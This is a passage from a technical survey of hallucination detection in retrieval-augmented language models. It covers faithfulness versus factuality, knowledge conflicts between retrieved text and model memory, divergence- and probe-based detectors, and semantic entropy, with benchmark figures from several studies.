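*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect on real detectors. On a new benchmark called TRIVIA+, a judge prompted with a few worked examples had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.692 against human labels. Its F1 rose to 0.929 against labels that the same judge had produced without the examples, even though those labels matched the human ones for only 74.9% of the answers. With the examples, the judge presumably repeated many of its earlier mistakes, which then counted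 as correct.

### True statements that fail the check

If a page misprints a 14% reduction in strokes as 24% and the model answers "14%" from memory, the answer is true but unfaithful to the page. Both scoring rules correctly flag it because it contradicts what the page says.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, call this "harmful factuality hallucination". In their example, a user asks a model to summarize a student's work that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary instead calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. Every fact in the summary is right, but a teacher who relies on it won't learn what the student wrote. The same problem arises with legal evidence or medical records, where the reader may need to know exactly what a document contains, including its mistakes.

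To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced people, places and other entities with wrong ones. One method added noise to an entity's vector and chose the nearest word, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. Another prompted a language model for a plausible substitute. Models then summarised or rephrased the altered texts, and a program counted a correction whenever the original entity appeared in the output and the substitute did not.

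In summaries of texts altered by the first method, GPT-4o corrected 5.35% of the entities and GPT-4o-mini corrected 2.81%. These rates are low mainly because a summary leaves out most of the entities in a text. Of the altered entities that appeared in the summaries in some form, GPT-4o corrected about 32% and GPT-4o-mini about 19%. The second method's substitutes were harder to spot or more convincing. GPT-4o corrected about 10% of those that its summaries mentioned.

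Omissions also explain much of the apparent effect of an entity's position in the text. GPT-4o corrected 11.81% of the altered entities in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% in the last quarter. Among the altered entities its summaries mentioned, the rates were about 41% and 21%.

A short instruction to use only the given text, and no internal knowledge, roughly halved the number of corrections GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o made. The instruction makes the output more faithful to that text, but in the drug example it would also make the model more likely to repeat the misprint.

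True additions are harder for a checker to catch than corrections because they are neutral, so only the stricter rule can flag them. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHSumBench, a test of such additions with 1,336 summaries of news articles. About a third of the summaries are sound. The researchers made the rest by adding a true or false description of something in the article to a sound summary. In one summary, the description added to Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom" in the true version and "a city in America" in the false one.

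The judges had to sort the summaries into these three groups. GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.461, compared with 0.319 for random guessing. It reached 0.501 with a method that looked for evidence in the article and then searched for whatever was missing. The true additions were the main difficulty. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors, and in 19 of them it had labeled an addition as faithful, either because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the article contained the fact. All the additions were artificially made by attaching a description to a name, so the scores may not carry over to the additions that models make on their own.

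These cases show why RAG operators should investigate a flagged claim before changing it. An automatic repair step that rewrites every flagged claim to match the source will change the correct 14% back to 24%. A better answer would give the page's figure and say that it may be a misprint, so the user sees both the evidence and the reason to doubt it.

### What current detectors achieve

Recent results differ widely, partly because studies define errors differently and score different units. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) scored whole answers in *SIRIN*, a toolkit that runs many detectors on the same data. Other studies scored single claims. The table gives a selection of results, with each study's definition of an error.

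| Dataset | What counts as an error | Detector | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | An answer with content that the evidence does not support | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned as a judge | AUROC 0.935, F1 0.714 | Parchiev and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, question answering | The same | GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, without extra training | AUROC 0.888, F1 0.600 | Parchiev and colleagues |
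| RAGTruth, question answering | The same | DeBERTa-v3-large, a fine-tuned NLI-style classifier | AUROC 0.816, F1 0.514 | Parchiev and colleagues |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned as a judge | AUROC 0.870, F1 0.702 | Parchiev and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, single claims | A claim that overlaps text marked by annotators as hallucinated | A claim-level verifier | AUROC 0.881, precision 0.401, recall 0.858 | *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* |
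| Twelve datasets | A claim that contradicts or misinterprets the document, or that the document cannot verify | FaithLens, with 8 billion parameters | Macro-F1 0.864 | Si and colleagues |
| Twelve datasets | The same | GPT-5.2 as a judge | Macro-F1 0.861 | Si and colleagues |
| TRIVIA+ | An answer with a sentence that the text contradicts or does not mention | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | F1 0.694 | Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues |
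| HaluEval | A wrong answer that a model wrote on request | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | F1 0.996 | Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues |

The macro-F1 figures aren't comparable with the others because macro-F1 averages the F1 for finding errors with the F1 for recognising faithful claims, and the second is usually easier when most claims are faithful. The two FaithLens rows can be compared with each other, and they show that a small specialised model can match a much larger one. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

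A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The claim-level verifier had an AUROC of 0.881, but only 1,035 of its 2,584 flags were correct. In that test, 17% of the claims were hallucinated, so even a modest error rate on the other claims produced more false flags than correct ones.

F1 can mislead in the opposite direction, making a poor detector look good. On RAGTruth's data-to-text task, in which models write prose from structured records, the DeBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.783, the best of its three RAGTruth results, but its AUROC was 0.490, slightly worse than chance. A detector that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.783 if about 64% of the answers contain errors, so this classifier had probably learned little more than to flag almost every answer.

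The near-perfect result on HaluEval comes from deliberate errors, which the dataset's makers had GPT-3.5 write. The same fine-tuning method that reached an F1 of 0.996 there reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, whose errors arose naturally. Deliberate errors seem to have a recognisable style. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues plotted the vectors of the answers, the deliberate errors were separate from the correct answers, but the natural errors were mixed in with them.

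Long passages make the task even harder. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge's F1 was 0.712 when the retrieved text had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.621 when it had more than 5,000. The fine-tuned Mistral detector's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Even after two rounds of training, individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six judgments for each answer.

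## Comparing the retrieved text with the model's memory

If a model repeats a false passage, checking its answer against that passage won't reveal the error. But the model may have learned the right answer in training, as the model that recommended glue on pizza had, so some detectors compare the retrieved text with the model's memory. They have to infer that memory from what the model outputs without the text, or from the numbers inside the model while it processes the text.

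### Creating conflicts for study

Most research on these conflicts uses entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions paired with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type, such as a different person or date. Then they gave the model the question and the altered passage. If the model returned the original answer, it was using its memory, and if it returned the substitute, it was using the passage. The NQ-Swap test applies this technique to Natural Questions.

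The memorisation ratio summarises the results. If $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model returns the original answer, and $p_s$ the share on which it returns the substitute, then

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The type of answer made a large difference. Longpre and colleagues found that their model tended to follow the passage when the original answer was a name or a place, and its memory when the answer was a number or a date. Substitutes of the wrong type seem easier to reject. When the researchers replaced a number with a word, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to those in its training data.

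Training also affects how much a model relies on its memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained to read several passages at once, and its memorisation ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The model relied more on its memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often.

A low ratio does not always mean that the model preferred the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer, in which case the test item contains no conflict.

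*Task Matters* reduced this problem by asking the model each question in several wordings. It counted an answer as part of the model's memory only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternatives. It then paired the question with passages of different kinds. If the model answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, one passage might support that answer, a second might give a plausible alternative, such as the gravity of Mars, and a third might give an implausible one, such as a dance party.

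### Which source models follow

Recent models still mix the two sources when the prompt tells them to use only one. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. In another test, the model was told to use only the passage, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Accuracy on agreeing passages overstates how well the model follows the instruction, because either source gives the expected answer.

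Judge models have the same weakness. In one example, the researchers had a language model rewrite a passage about toothache to make it implausible. The new version recommended motor oil, and the tested model repeated this advice in its answer. Both the passage and the answer matched the reference answer, which said only that people can treat a toothache at home. GPT-4o, the judge, still marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human annotator, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

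Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured both directions of failure on 920 pairs of real web pages, as opposed to fabricated medical evidence. Each pair gives opposite answers to a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, and experts had settled the right answer. The model answers with no page, with the correct page and with the incorrect page. Over-reliance on memory is the rate at which the correct page fails to fix a wrong answer:

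$$P_{\text{over-reliance}} = P(\text{wrong with the correct page} \mid \text{wrong with no page})$$

Vulnerability to misleading text is the rate at which the incorrect page spoils a right answer:

$$P_{\text{vulnerability}} = P(\text{wrong with the incorrect page} \mid \text{right with no page})$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, over-reliance was 66.5% and vulnerability 58.7%. For Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training, the rates were 38.3% and 31.9%. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail through over-reliance on memory. However, the two rates have different denominators. Llama was right on 77.9% of the instances with no page, so few of its answers needed fixing. It stayed wrong despite a correct page on about 15% of all instances, but switched from right to wrong after an incorrect page on 40.3%. (That last figure implies a vulnerability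 of about 52%, lower than the reported 58.7%, but the order is the same.)

Poor reading may also account for some of the measured over-reliance. Llama switched from right to wrong on 15.3% of the instances when the page was correct, which a preference for memory can't explain. The pages averaged 2,347 words, so the model may have missed the relevant information.

GPT-4o was much better at reading the retrieved pages. Its accuracy was 77.5% with no page, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with the incorrect one. These figures imply an over-reliance of at most 11% and a vulnerability of at least 17%. False text is the greater danger for such a model, and a way to detect the conflict would be useful.

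### Measuring how far the text moves the output

One kind of detector runs the model twice, once with the passage and the question in the input and once with the question alone. At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let $p_{\text{text}}$ be these probabilities with the passage, $p_{\text{mem}}$ the probabilities without it, and $\bar{p}$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

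$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, \bar{p}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{mem}} \,\|\, \bar{p}), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{r(y)}$$

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ if they have no token in common.

Suppose the question is how much drug X lowers the risk of stroke, and the only possible answers are "24%" and "no effect". With a retrieved passage that reports 24%, the model gives "24%" a probability of 0.90. Without the passage, it gives "24%" a probability of 0.20 and "no effect" 0.80. The average probabilities of the two answers are 0.55 and 0.45, the two KL terms are 0.293 and 0.258, and the divergence is the average of those terms, 0.275. The table compares this case with two others.

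| What the model remembers about X | Probability of "24%" without the passage | Divergence | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.368 |
| It lowers the risk by 24% | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.175 |

The middle row shows that divergence measures how much the passage changed the model's predictions, which can happen without a contradiction. If the model has no remembered answer, the passage has nothing to contradict but still changes the predictions. The divergence is larger when there are more possible answers. If the model spread its probability over many figures and gave "24%" only 0.01, the divergence would be about 0.50 or more, higher than in the real conflict.

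*CoCoA* (2025) therefore adds a second measurement, the entropy gap. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y)$, is a measure of uncertainty, and the gap is the amount by which the passage reduces it:

$$\Delta H = H(p_{\text{mem}}) - H(p_{\text{text}})$$

In the example, the gap is largest when the model remembers nothing. The gap is the same for conflict and agreement, but the divergence clearly separates those two cases. A detector that uses both measurements can therefore tell all three cases apart. *CoCoA* also replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

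Most tokens in a longer answer are words such as "the" and "of", on which the retrieved text and the model's memory do not conflict. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *FIDES* that the conflict is concentrated in a few tokens that carry the answer. Their method scores each token with a weighted sum of three measures: the divergence, the distance between the model's internal states in the two runs, and the change in its prediction between the middle and final layers. In their tests, the tokens that carried the answer received 3.3 times as much weight as the others, and the score identified them with an AUROC of 0.923. This AUROC does not measure whether the answer is right.

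These methods use the divergence to change the answer, mostly through contrastive decoding. If $z_{\text{text}}$ and $z_{\text{mem}}$ are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities in the two runs, the decoder uses

$$z = (1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{text}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{mem}}$$

This favours whatever the passage made more likely. An early method, context-aware decoding, keeps $\alpha$ fixed. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets $\alpha$ to the divergence, so the text has more influence when the conflict is larger. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) notes that with little conflict, AdaCAD is close to ordinary decoding. In the first row of the table, $\alpha$ would be 0.275, and the probability of "24%" would rise from 0.90 to 0.96.

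On NQ-Swap, these methods make the model follow the passage more often, as intended. Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 70.2% of the time with ordinary decoding, 84.2% with AdaCAD and 88.2% with FIDES. But the answers in these passages are false, so a perfect score would mean the model repeated every planted error. Yu and colleagues say that their method assumes the retrieved text should override the model's memory, and that it can faithfully follow wrong evidence.

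### Reading the conflict from inside the model

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer adds to a running list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers. If $h^l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and $w$ is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, then

$$P(\text{conflict} \mid h^l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h^l}}$$

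Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B to detect whether a passage supported or contradicted the model's own answer. They first recorded the model's answers to questions from NQ-Swap without any passage. Then they gave it each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted this answer. They trained a separate probe for each layer on the hidden state at the last position of the input, just before the model produced its first word.

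In the early layers, the probes did no better than guessing. The signal appeared at around layer 8 of 32 and peaked at layers 13 and 14, where a probe detected a conflict with 90% accuracy. Another set of probes predicted which source the model would use, and these improved until layer 16. The researchers suggest that the model detects the conflict first and selects a source slightly later. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), probes on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B also worked best in the middle layers.

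The best layer for detecting a conflict depends on the kind of conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compared several kinds and found that conflicts requiring world knowledge or several steps of reasoning appeared in deeper layers. A probe trained on swapped names may therefore read the wrong layer for subtler contradictions.

A probe takes little compute because it needs no second run of the model, and it can flag a conflict before the model has written anything. But high accuracy on NQ-Swap doesn't prove that a probe detects conflict with memory, partly because the conflicting passages are also the edited ones. A substituted name can fit badly with the rest of its passage, and a probe might learn to recognise that instead. A good control would use edited passages on subjects about which the model has stored no facts, where a true conflict probe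 should not flag anything.

The other weakness is that conflicts may be much rarer in practice. If one question in twenty involved a conflict, and the probe were right 90% of the time both on those questions and on the rest, only about a third of the conflicts it reported would be real. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem in training. Its probe labels every token while a model reasons about images and text, and few tokens involve a conflict. The researchers had to give those tokens extra weight because the probe could otherwise have done well by never reporting a conflict.

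### Scoring reliance on each source

Some detectors don't look for a conflict directly. They estimate how much the model used the text and how much it used its memory, and flag answers that seem to come mostly from memory. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, combine two scores for each token $t$:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \lambda\, \mathcal{I}_t - (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{E}_t$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_t$ measures reliance on the external text and $\mathcal{I}_t$ measures reliance on internal knowledge. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two count equally. An answer's score is the average of its token scores, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

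To measure reliance on the text, LUMINA replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and checks how much the next-token probabilities change. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes account of how similar the tokens are in meaning. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,(1 - k)\,(p - p')^2$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the first answer with the retrieved and the random documents, and $k$ is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A shift from "reduced" to "lowered" therefore counts for little, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence would treat the two words as entirely different.

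The measure of internal knowledge uses the layers. LUMINA converts the hidden state after each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Let $p_l(x)$ be the probability at layer $l$ of the token $x$ that the model finally ranks first, and let $L$ be the number of layers. Then

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l \left(1 - \min\left\{\frac{p_l(x)}{p_L(x)},\, 1\right\}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l \,/\, H(p_l)}$$

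The numerator is large if $x$ becomes likely only in the late layers, and the denominator adjusts for how uncertain each layer is. The idea is that if $x$ becomes likely late, the model was still adding its own knowledge. That is plausible, but $x$ might also become likely late because it requires a difficult inference from the passage.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the scores behave as their names suggest. For example, reliance on the text was higher with documents than without them, and reliance on memory was lower. All four tests gave highly significant results on each of four models, but with more than 65,000 tokens, even a small average difference would be statistically significant.

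They then measured how well LUMINA detected hallucinations in RAGTruth and in HalluRAG, a set of free-form answers to questions. The table also gives results for a simpler method that uses only the entropy of the model's output.

| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA | RAGTruth: entropy | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.768 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
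| Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.707 | No data | No data |
| Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

All the figures are AUROC. LUMINA scores higher in every row, but its lead is less than 0.01 in two comparisons, so some of its success may come from detecting plain uncertainty.

LUMINA assumes that the retrieved text is relevant, correct and sufficient to answer the question. Yeh and colleagues relaxed this assumption by deleting up to 30% of the sentences in the documents, and the results were stable for three of the four models. However, the deletions made the documents incomplete but not false. A false document would reverse the logic of the score, because the model should then rely on its memory.

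In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a similar pair of scores but trained a classifier to combine them. For each part of the answer, the text score measures its similarity in meaning to the part of the document the model paid most attention to. The memory score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's word predictions before and after each feed-forward block, a layer component that earlier research has linked to stored facts. Using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, they computed 476 such scores for each part of an answer about company financial reports.

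The classifier caught 89.8% of the hallucinated answers that Qwen3-0.6B wrote, but only 63.9% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.747 (the study does not give an AUROC). GPT-5 as a judge reached an F1 of 0.844. On answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the classifier reached 0.754 and GPT-5 0.769, although the classifier's scores still came from Qwen3-0.6B. This raises a doubt about what those scores measure, because scores from Qwen3-0.6B can't show what GPT-4.1 mini remembered. The classifier must be using something about the answer and the document. Tan and colleagues argue that any model's internal signals can show whether an answer depends on its document.

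### A conflict does not show which source is wrong

The divergence, like the conflict itself, does not show which source to trust. In the drug X example, the divergence is 0.275 regardless of whether the passage or the model's memory is right.

Pham and Tran built a benchmark, GRACE, to test how much this matters. Each question comes with four versions of a set of linked facts from Wikidata. One is correct, one lacks the link that leads to the answer, one has that link pointing to a wrong entity, and one contains both the right and wrong links. The question and the model's memory stay the same, so any change in the result comes from the text. A system's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

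They found higher average divergence for false text, but this is a weak signal for a single question. With Llama, the false version had the higher divergence in 68% of 300 questions, where chance would give 50%. Divergence also did not show whether the model's memory contained the right answer, presumably because a different wrong answer in memory conflicts with the false text just as much as the right one does.

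AdaCAD gives the text more weight as the divergence rises, which increased errors on GRACE when the text was false. Pham and Tran looked at 267 cases in which Llama had the correct answer in memory but the text was false. Ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of them, context-aware decoding in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. Each method was right in only 11% to 13% of the cases. The extra errors came mostly from cases in which ordinary decoding had declined to answer. AdaCAD's score also fell as the divergence rose, from −38.2 on the third of false texts with the lowest divergence to −79.1 on the third with the highest.

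With correct text, AdaCAD had the best score of any method, 66.8 against 55.7 for ordinary decoding. That is a gain of about 11 points, but judging by the 267 cases, AdaCAD loses about 50 points on false text. It therefore improves on ordinary decoding overall only if more than roughly four in five texts are correct. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

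The paper also proves a general result. Among conflicts, let $\rho_c$ be the share in which the text is right and $\rho_m$ the share in which memory is right. A rule may use the divergence in any way it likes to choose between following the text, following memory and declining to answer. Let $f_c$ and $f_m$ be the shares of conflicts in which it ends up following the text and following memory. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the size of the divergence is unrelated to which source is right, the rule's average score per conflict is

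$$f_c\,(2\rho_c - 1) + f_m\,(2\rho_m - 1)$$

This formula does not include the divergence, so using the divergence cannot improve a rule's score. For example, if the text is right in 70% of conflicts, always following it scores 0.4 points per conflict, and no rule that uses the divergence can score higher.

To do better, a system needs information about each source separately. Pham and Tran ask the model six times to write down what it knows about the facts in the text, and treat a statement that recurs every time as more reliable than one that appears once. They also let the operator state how often the text is right in general. If $P$ is the probability of an answer from the text, estimated for a setting in which a share $\pi_0$ of texts is right, then for a setting with a share $\pi$ it becomes $P'$, where

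$$\text{logit}\,P' = \text{logit}\,P + \text{logit}\,\pi - \text{logit}\,\pi_0, \qquad \text{logit}\,x = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Suppose an answer has a 0.60 probability of being right when a quarter of the texts are right. With the same disagreement, that probability rises to 0.98 if 90% of the texts are right and falls to 0.19 if only 5% are.

When a quarter of the texts were entirely correct, the system scored 35.0 with Llama and 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 27.5 and 22.6 for ordinary reading. Its probabilities were much less accurate on an outside test, ClashEval, where it assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

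### Asking the model to argue it out

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities or hidden states. Chen and colleagues designed Context-Driven Decomposition for this situation. A prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. Give the answer that the text implies.
2. Give the answer from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and judge whether it goes against established facts.
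5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The main test used 2,250 questions, each with an original text and a version into which Gemini 2.5 Flash had introduced an error or a distraction. The same model then answered the questions. With the altered texts, the procedure raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. Accuracy improved most for swapped entities, from 58.4% to 88.0%. With only an instruction to override the text when it conflicts with established facts, the model reached 73.5% overall, so telling it to check accounted for much of the benefit.

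With the original texts, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%, presumably because the procedure led the model to abandon correct answers. Together, these figures mean that the procedure improves accuracy only if more than about 54% of the texts contain an error. Few search systems return errors that often, so a system would have to use the procedure selectively.

Chen and colleagues used a contradiction score to decide which questions get the longer procedure. On altered texts, the score selected 30% of the questions and overall accuracy was 68.5%, compared with about 67.5% expected from choosing 30% at random. The score was therefore hardly better than chance at finding the questions that would benefit from the longer procedure.

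The biggest doubt is about the second step, in which the model states its "own" answer with the text already in its prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest asking for the answer separately, without the text. Their results also suggest that memory can't explain all of the gain, since the model answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly without any text, compared with 78.1% with altered texts. Many of the altered texts must still have contained clues to the right answer, as the researchers also suspect.

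The written steps also don't always control the answer. When the researchers inserted a statement that no conflict existed and that the model should trust the text completely, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same insertion hardly affected three Claude models, even though the procedure had improved their accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points. Users therefore can't assume that a sensible account of a conflict in the output led to the answer.

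### When memory is silent or shares the error

All of these methods can catch an error only when the model's memory differs from the text. Suppose the passage wrongly says that drug X lowers the risk of stroke by 24%, and the model learned the same false figure in training. The divergence is then 0.010, the same as if the figure were right. A detector that does well on conflicts should therefore be tested separately on questions where text and memory agree.

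If the model has no memory of X, the divergence can be large, as in the example with many possible figures. But it is large for every passage that contains information new to the model, whether true or false. A threshold low enough to catch the false passages would also flag the new information that retrieval is meant to supply.

Eliciting a model's knowledge doesn't help if it has none on the subject. Pham and Tran tested their system on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, which the models answered wrongly 60% of the time without documents. With Qwen, the system scored 2.0, while ordinary reading scored 11.4. Raising the stated share of correct texts to 99% increased the system's score to 8.8, mostly because it then gave less weight to the memory it was supposed to use.

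These comparisons are especially likely to miss wrong-entity answers. A search tends to return evidence about a similar drug when little has been written about the right one, and the model has probably learned little about that drug either. If the model attributes drug Y's 24% figure to drug X and has no memory of X, the divergence shows only that the passage supplied a figure, and a conflict probe has nothing to detect. A reliance score may even make the answer look sound. The figure would disappear if random documents replaced the passage, so LUMINA would register strong reliance on the text, which it treats as a sign of a sound answer.

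## Comparing the model's answers with one another

We can also look for disagreement by asking the model the same question several times and comparing its answers. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers tend to vary when the probability is spread over several of them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The same model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

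### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so a comparison of the wording would exaggerate the disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a way around this, which Farquhar and colleagues developed further. The detector first collects several answers. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. Finally, it measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups. If $n_c$ of the $M$ answers fall in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

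$$SE = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M} \ln \frac{n_c}{M}$$

This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose a model answers ten times how much drug X lowers the risk of stroke. Six answers say 24%, three say it has no effect, and one says 31%. Then

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.898$$

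If all ten answers differed, the result would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$. If all ten were 24%, there would be one group, and the result would be $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. It would be zero even if 24% were wrong, because the formula uses only the group sizes. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy reflects how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers, not the probability that it is true.

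Farquhar and colleagues took ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Their method reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. For longer texts, they split the answer into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the replies varied. The grouping can raise false alarms, as it did in one case by separating "1998" from "1 October 1998".

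They aimed the method only at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily, and they say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. They also withheld the passages that came with the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. The 0.790 is therefore not evidence about retrieval-augmented answers.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that this method misses. They compared a model's default answer, produced by always choosing the most likely token, with 15 more answers sampled with some randomness. A wrong default answer is a self-consistent error if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any of them differs in meaning.

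Taking more samples exposes some errors that a few samples would all repeat. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, three samples will all give it in 86% of cases, but 15 samples will all give it in only 46%. If the model gives that answer 99.9% of the time, 15 samples will all give it in more than 98% of cases.

The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and quiz questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total in larger models, which lowers the highest recall a sampling check can reach.

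Evidence from other models is more limited. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by a Sonnet model. In four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases, all three extra samples supported the wrong answer. The audit covered too few errors to estimate a rate.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) uses a looser test, counting an error as repeated if at least two of three wrong answers agree. By this measure, three models repeated 59% to 77% of their errors, but a fourth, Dream, repeated only 16% to 30%. Dream and another model, LLaDA, both failed on 347 questions. Only LLaDA repeated its answer on 181 of these, and only Dream did on 17. Whether an error repeats therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

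Training after the initial stage may also affect how well semantic entropy detects errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for versions trained to follow instructions. In models with such further training, 68.4% of high-confidence errors named the same false entity in all ten samples. However, semantic entropy worked on the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, which had also had this kind of training. The two studies used different sampling settings, which could explain part of the difference between their results.

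### How other detectors handle repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on each type of error separately. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two datasets. The researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
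| The model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones, where it scored slightly below chance. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the detector can rate them as more suspicious than an error that never changes. The test makes this failure almost inevitable because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. The drop for the detectors in the other rows is more informative because they don't compare samples.

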